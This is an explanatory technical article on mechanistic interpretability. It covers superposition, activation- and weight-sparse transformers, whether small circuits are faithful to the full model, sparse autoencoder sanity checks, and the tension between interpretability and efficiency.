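Superposition explains why a neuron can be rarely active and still have several meanings. Suppose a model needs to recognise knitting patterns and tax law but has only one neuron available for both. In a gated layer, activations can be positive or negative, so the neuron can output 1 for knitting and −1 for tax law, and later layers can tell them apart by the sign. If both occur on the same token, the activations cancel and the model misses both.

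Let each feature occur on a share p of tokens, independently of the other. If the neuron represents only knitting, the model misses tax law on a share p of tokens. If it represents both, the model misses two features on a share p² of tokens. The average number of missed features per token is then

$$\text{knitting only: } p \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } 2p^2$$

| How often each feature occurs | Missed, knitting only | Missed, shared | Tokens on which the shared neuron is active |
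|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% |

Sharing a neuron between two features doesn't help when the features are common, but it reduces errors fiftyfold when each occurs on 1% of tokens. The neuron is then inactive on 98% of tokens but still responds to two unrelated features. ReLU neurons can't have negative outputs, but several together can separate features that each neuron can't distinguish on its own, as with the three neurons that jointly identified "social security".

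Limiting the number of active neurons does little to prevent this kind of sharing, because sharing barely changes that number. Two separate neurons would average 0.02 active per token, compared with 0.0198 for the shared neuron. Sharing does reduce the total number of neurons needed, so a model probably needs a wider layer to avoid it.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

*Sparse Transformer*, in which a sparse model's neurons got better descriptions than a dense model's, tested width and sparsity separately. The team trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories. Each model had five layers and token vectors of 256 entries, and its feed-forward layers had 256 to 16,384 neurons. In some models, a top-k rule after ReLU kept 8 to 64 of those neurons active. The others had no top-k rule.

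GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each of four models, then used each description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model of the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
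| Sparse model, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Increasing width alone helped a little. Limiting the number of active neurons helped much more, probably because a layer with only eight active neurons can't spread each feature over dozens of them.

Some of the gain may come from removing weak activations, which also raised description scores when Ye and colleagues tested ordinary models. In those tests, the ignored values made up most of the layer's output, whereas the sparse model's eight active neurons produce all of its layer's output. Scoring the wide dense model on only its eight largest activations would show how much of the improvement depends on sparse training.

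The team also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the output with an error of about 8% of the variance, but each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One dense neuron responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", while the sparse layer had separate neurons for these words, with different effects on the next word. This is direct evidence that compressing a sparse layer into fewer neurons produces polysemantic ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training works this way.

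Sparser models needed to be wider to predict text equally well. Over the 35 models, the loss approximately followed

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K the number active. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes a layer about 2.3 times as wide. All of this comes from tiny models whose neurons represent simple things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge may not separate as easily.

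### Making the weights sparse

Even if every neuron had one meaning, a dense model would connect each neuron to thousands of others. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post from OpenAI's work on this problem, distinguishes features that are rarely active from features with few connections. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections.

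Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but far less strictly, keeping the largest quarter of them at each point in the network.

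To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The search switches off individual neurons, attention channels and connections to the vector that passes between layers by replacing each with its average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining parts.

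At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. However, size was measured by counting connections, which favours the sparse model. If 20 parts of a dense model feed 20 others, the circuit has 400 connections even if most of them do little, while in a sparse model most of those weights are zero and so not counted. Counting parts would be a fairer comparison.

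Some of the circuits are simple enough to read in full. The quote circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing quote.

Correctly predicting a model's behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, and a circuit for nested lists allowed such a test. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model miss a bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

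At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

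For existing models, the team tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. These results are preliminary and cover two tasks in a four-layer model.

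### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories and measured circuit size by counting parts instead of connections. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

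But small circuits didn't always match what the full model did. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 parts for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the behaviour from parts that served other purposes.

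Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. Many circuits from the 77 successful runs failed completely when both names had the same gender, presumably because their output was the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these same-gender sentences, so it can't have been using that shortcut. In other circuits, individual parts changed meaning once the rest of the model was switched off.

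These results cast more doubt on the search method than on sparse training. Drori also set the switched-off parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Circuits in ordinary models need the same scrutiny. These include the raw-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama, although their method ranks neurons by influence and doesn't train a selection to do well on the task.

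*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids circuits altogether. In it, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask when a single weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short rules for those tokens, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. This should undo at least 75% of the damage.
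4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply. This should undo at most 25%.
5. Repeat the test for the best rule on ten new stretches of text.

A rule that covers more than half of all tokens doesn't count. By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in a model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% were in one of Drori's sparse models. The share was 1.5% in the dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

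Comparing sparse and dense models is difficult because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better when they compared weights with similar effects. Their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and in every model they found no robust rule for at least 85% of the nonzero weights. Some of those weights may depend on meaning or on distant words, which short rules about neighbouring tokens can't express.

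### Sparse autoencoders

Retraining a large model with sparse weights is too expensive, so many researchers leave the model as it is and look for other directions in which its activations are sparse. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer vector z, and rebuilds x from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_d is the direction it stands for. In the form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises

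$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \textstyle\sum_i |z_i|\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents. The team's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B turn vectors of 2,304 entries into 73,728 latents, 80 to 320 of which are active on a token.

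Reconstruction alone would teach nothing about a model's features. With two latents per entry, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, an autoencoder can rebuild every vector perfectly:

$$x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The latents are then just the original entries under new names. Sparsity is what makes the autoencoder prefer some directions over others.

The sparsest directions aren't necessarily the model's own features, though. Suppose one direction means "red" and another, at right angles to it, means "square", and the model is processing a red square with an activation of 3 for each. Two separate latents add 6 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent for "red square" halfway between them needs an activation of only 4.24 (3√2). If red squares are common, the penalty favours a latent for the combination, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.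 (This assumes that all directions have length 1, so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by rescaling its latents.)

### The random-weights control

If latents reflect what a model has learned, those from an untrained model should be worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated those latents.

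In many settings, random and trained models had similar description scores and reconstruction errors. Descriptions failed almost completely only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that neurons in a random Gemma layer got nearly the same description scores as trained ones.

One response is that the readable features the autoencoders found really are present in the random network. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. Multiplying the words' vectors by a random matrix changes their directions but keeps this structure, so an autoencoder can recover it. In toy experiments, random layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

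The latents of trained and random models also differed in ways the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, and latents typically responded to one token or a few. A latent that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, so it scores well whether or not the model has learned anything.

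Earlier experiments had found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Description scores separated the two in one-layer language models, and autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that the smallest random models scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. They conclude that high average scores aren't evidence of learned computation, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail to find it.

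Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version's description scores matched those of ordinary autoencoders. Across their tests, such baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on description (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, latents under the 0.8 limit could still learn a good deal. A direction at the limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to its starting direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

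### Dense features and the right amount of sparsity

Autoencoders also learn some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many of these have a recognisable role, such as tracking position in the text, part of speech or uncertainty about the next word. Many researchers had regarded dense latents as errors. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions of these latents from the model's activations and trained new autoencoders, far fewer dense latents appeared, so the density seems to come from the model.

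This makes sense because every token has a position and a part of speech. The sparsity penalty on a latent that is active on every token is 100 times the penalty on an equally strong one active on 1% of tokens, so it discourages such features even when they are real. Any explanation that counts only rare latents as meaningful would leave these features out.

It is also hard to know how sparse the latents should be. In toy data with known features, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly in a middle range of λ and did worse at lower and higher values. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so there is no direct way to find that range.

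Sparse autoencoders may miss the true features even when set to the right level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 entries from 3,200 known features, with 20 active at a time on average, and set the autoencoders to match that number. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k version recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

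The small model in *Sparse Transformer* allows a similar test on real text because its neurons are known. With the correct number of latents and eight active, an autoencoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.465 to the neurons' true output weights. With four active, the average was 0.378, and no other autoencoder setting or design did noticeably better than 0.465. A transcoder, which has to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Changing what the network had to reproduce made more difference than changing the exact sparsity level.

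For weight-sparse models, the best level of sparsity depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between circuit size and capability, but too much made it worse. They also tried replacing the activations in each circuit with two values, since a neuron that is either on or off is simpler to explain. Fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this replacement work less well. A neuron that distinguishes no list, a list and a nested list needs three values, and counting connections doesn't measure that complexity.

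### Two goals for sparsity

Sparsity makes a model more efficient only if the model can skip weights with little loss of quality and the hardware runs faster as a result. For interpretability, each unit must have one meaning, and a small number of units must account for the output without leaving out anything important. The same model can serve both goals or only one, depending on what it is compared with.

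The next table compares three models from *Sparse Transformer*. The first projection needs 256 multiplications per neuron, because the model can't select the eight largest activations before computing them all. The second projection needs 256 per active neuron.

| | Dense, 1,024 neurons | Dense, 8,192 neurons | Sparse, 8 of 8,192 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.866 |
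| Multiplications per token and layer | 0.52 million | 4.19 million | 2.10 million |

The sparse model has more readable neurons than the dense model of the same width and needs half the arithmetic, but it predicts text somewhat less well. It needs four times as much arithmetic, and eight times as much memory for its feed-forward weights, as the dense model that predicts text equally well, even though 99.9% of its activations are zero. Someone who wants to minimize compute and memory would choose the dense model with 1,024 neurons. A built-in predictor like Spark Transformer's could reduce the arithmetic in the first projection, but nobody has tested whether the neurons would stay as readable.

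Sparsity can make a model more efficient without making its neurons readable. A neuron that represents both knitting and tax law can be skipped on 98% of tokens, and using two neurons instead would only take up more memory. A method like TEAL can also drop small activations if average accuracy hardly changes, but the SoLU models show that small activations can carry features, which an explanation that leaves them out would miss.

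Weight-sparse models show the conflict between interpretability and efficiency most clearly, because their few scattered connections make circuits readable but are also what GPUs handle worst. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. Based on arithmetic alone, a matrix with scattered weights would need to be at least 94% zeros to run as fast on the slower units as a dense matrix does on the faster ones. In their tests, using the slower units saved time only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.
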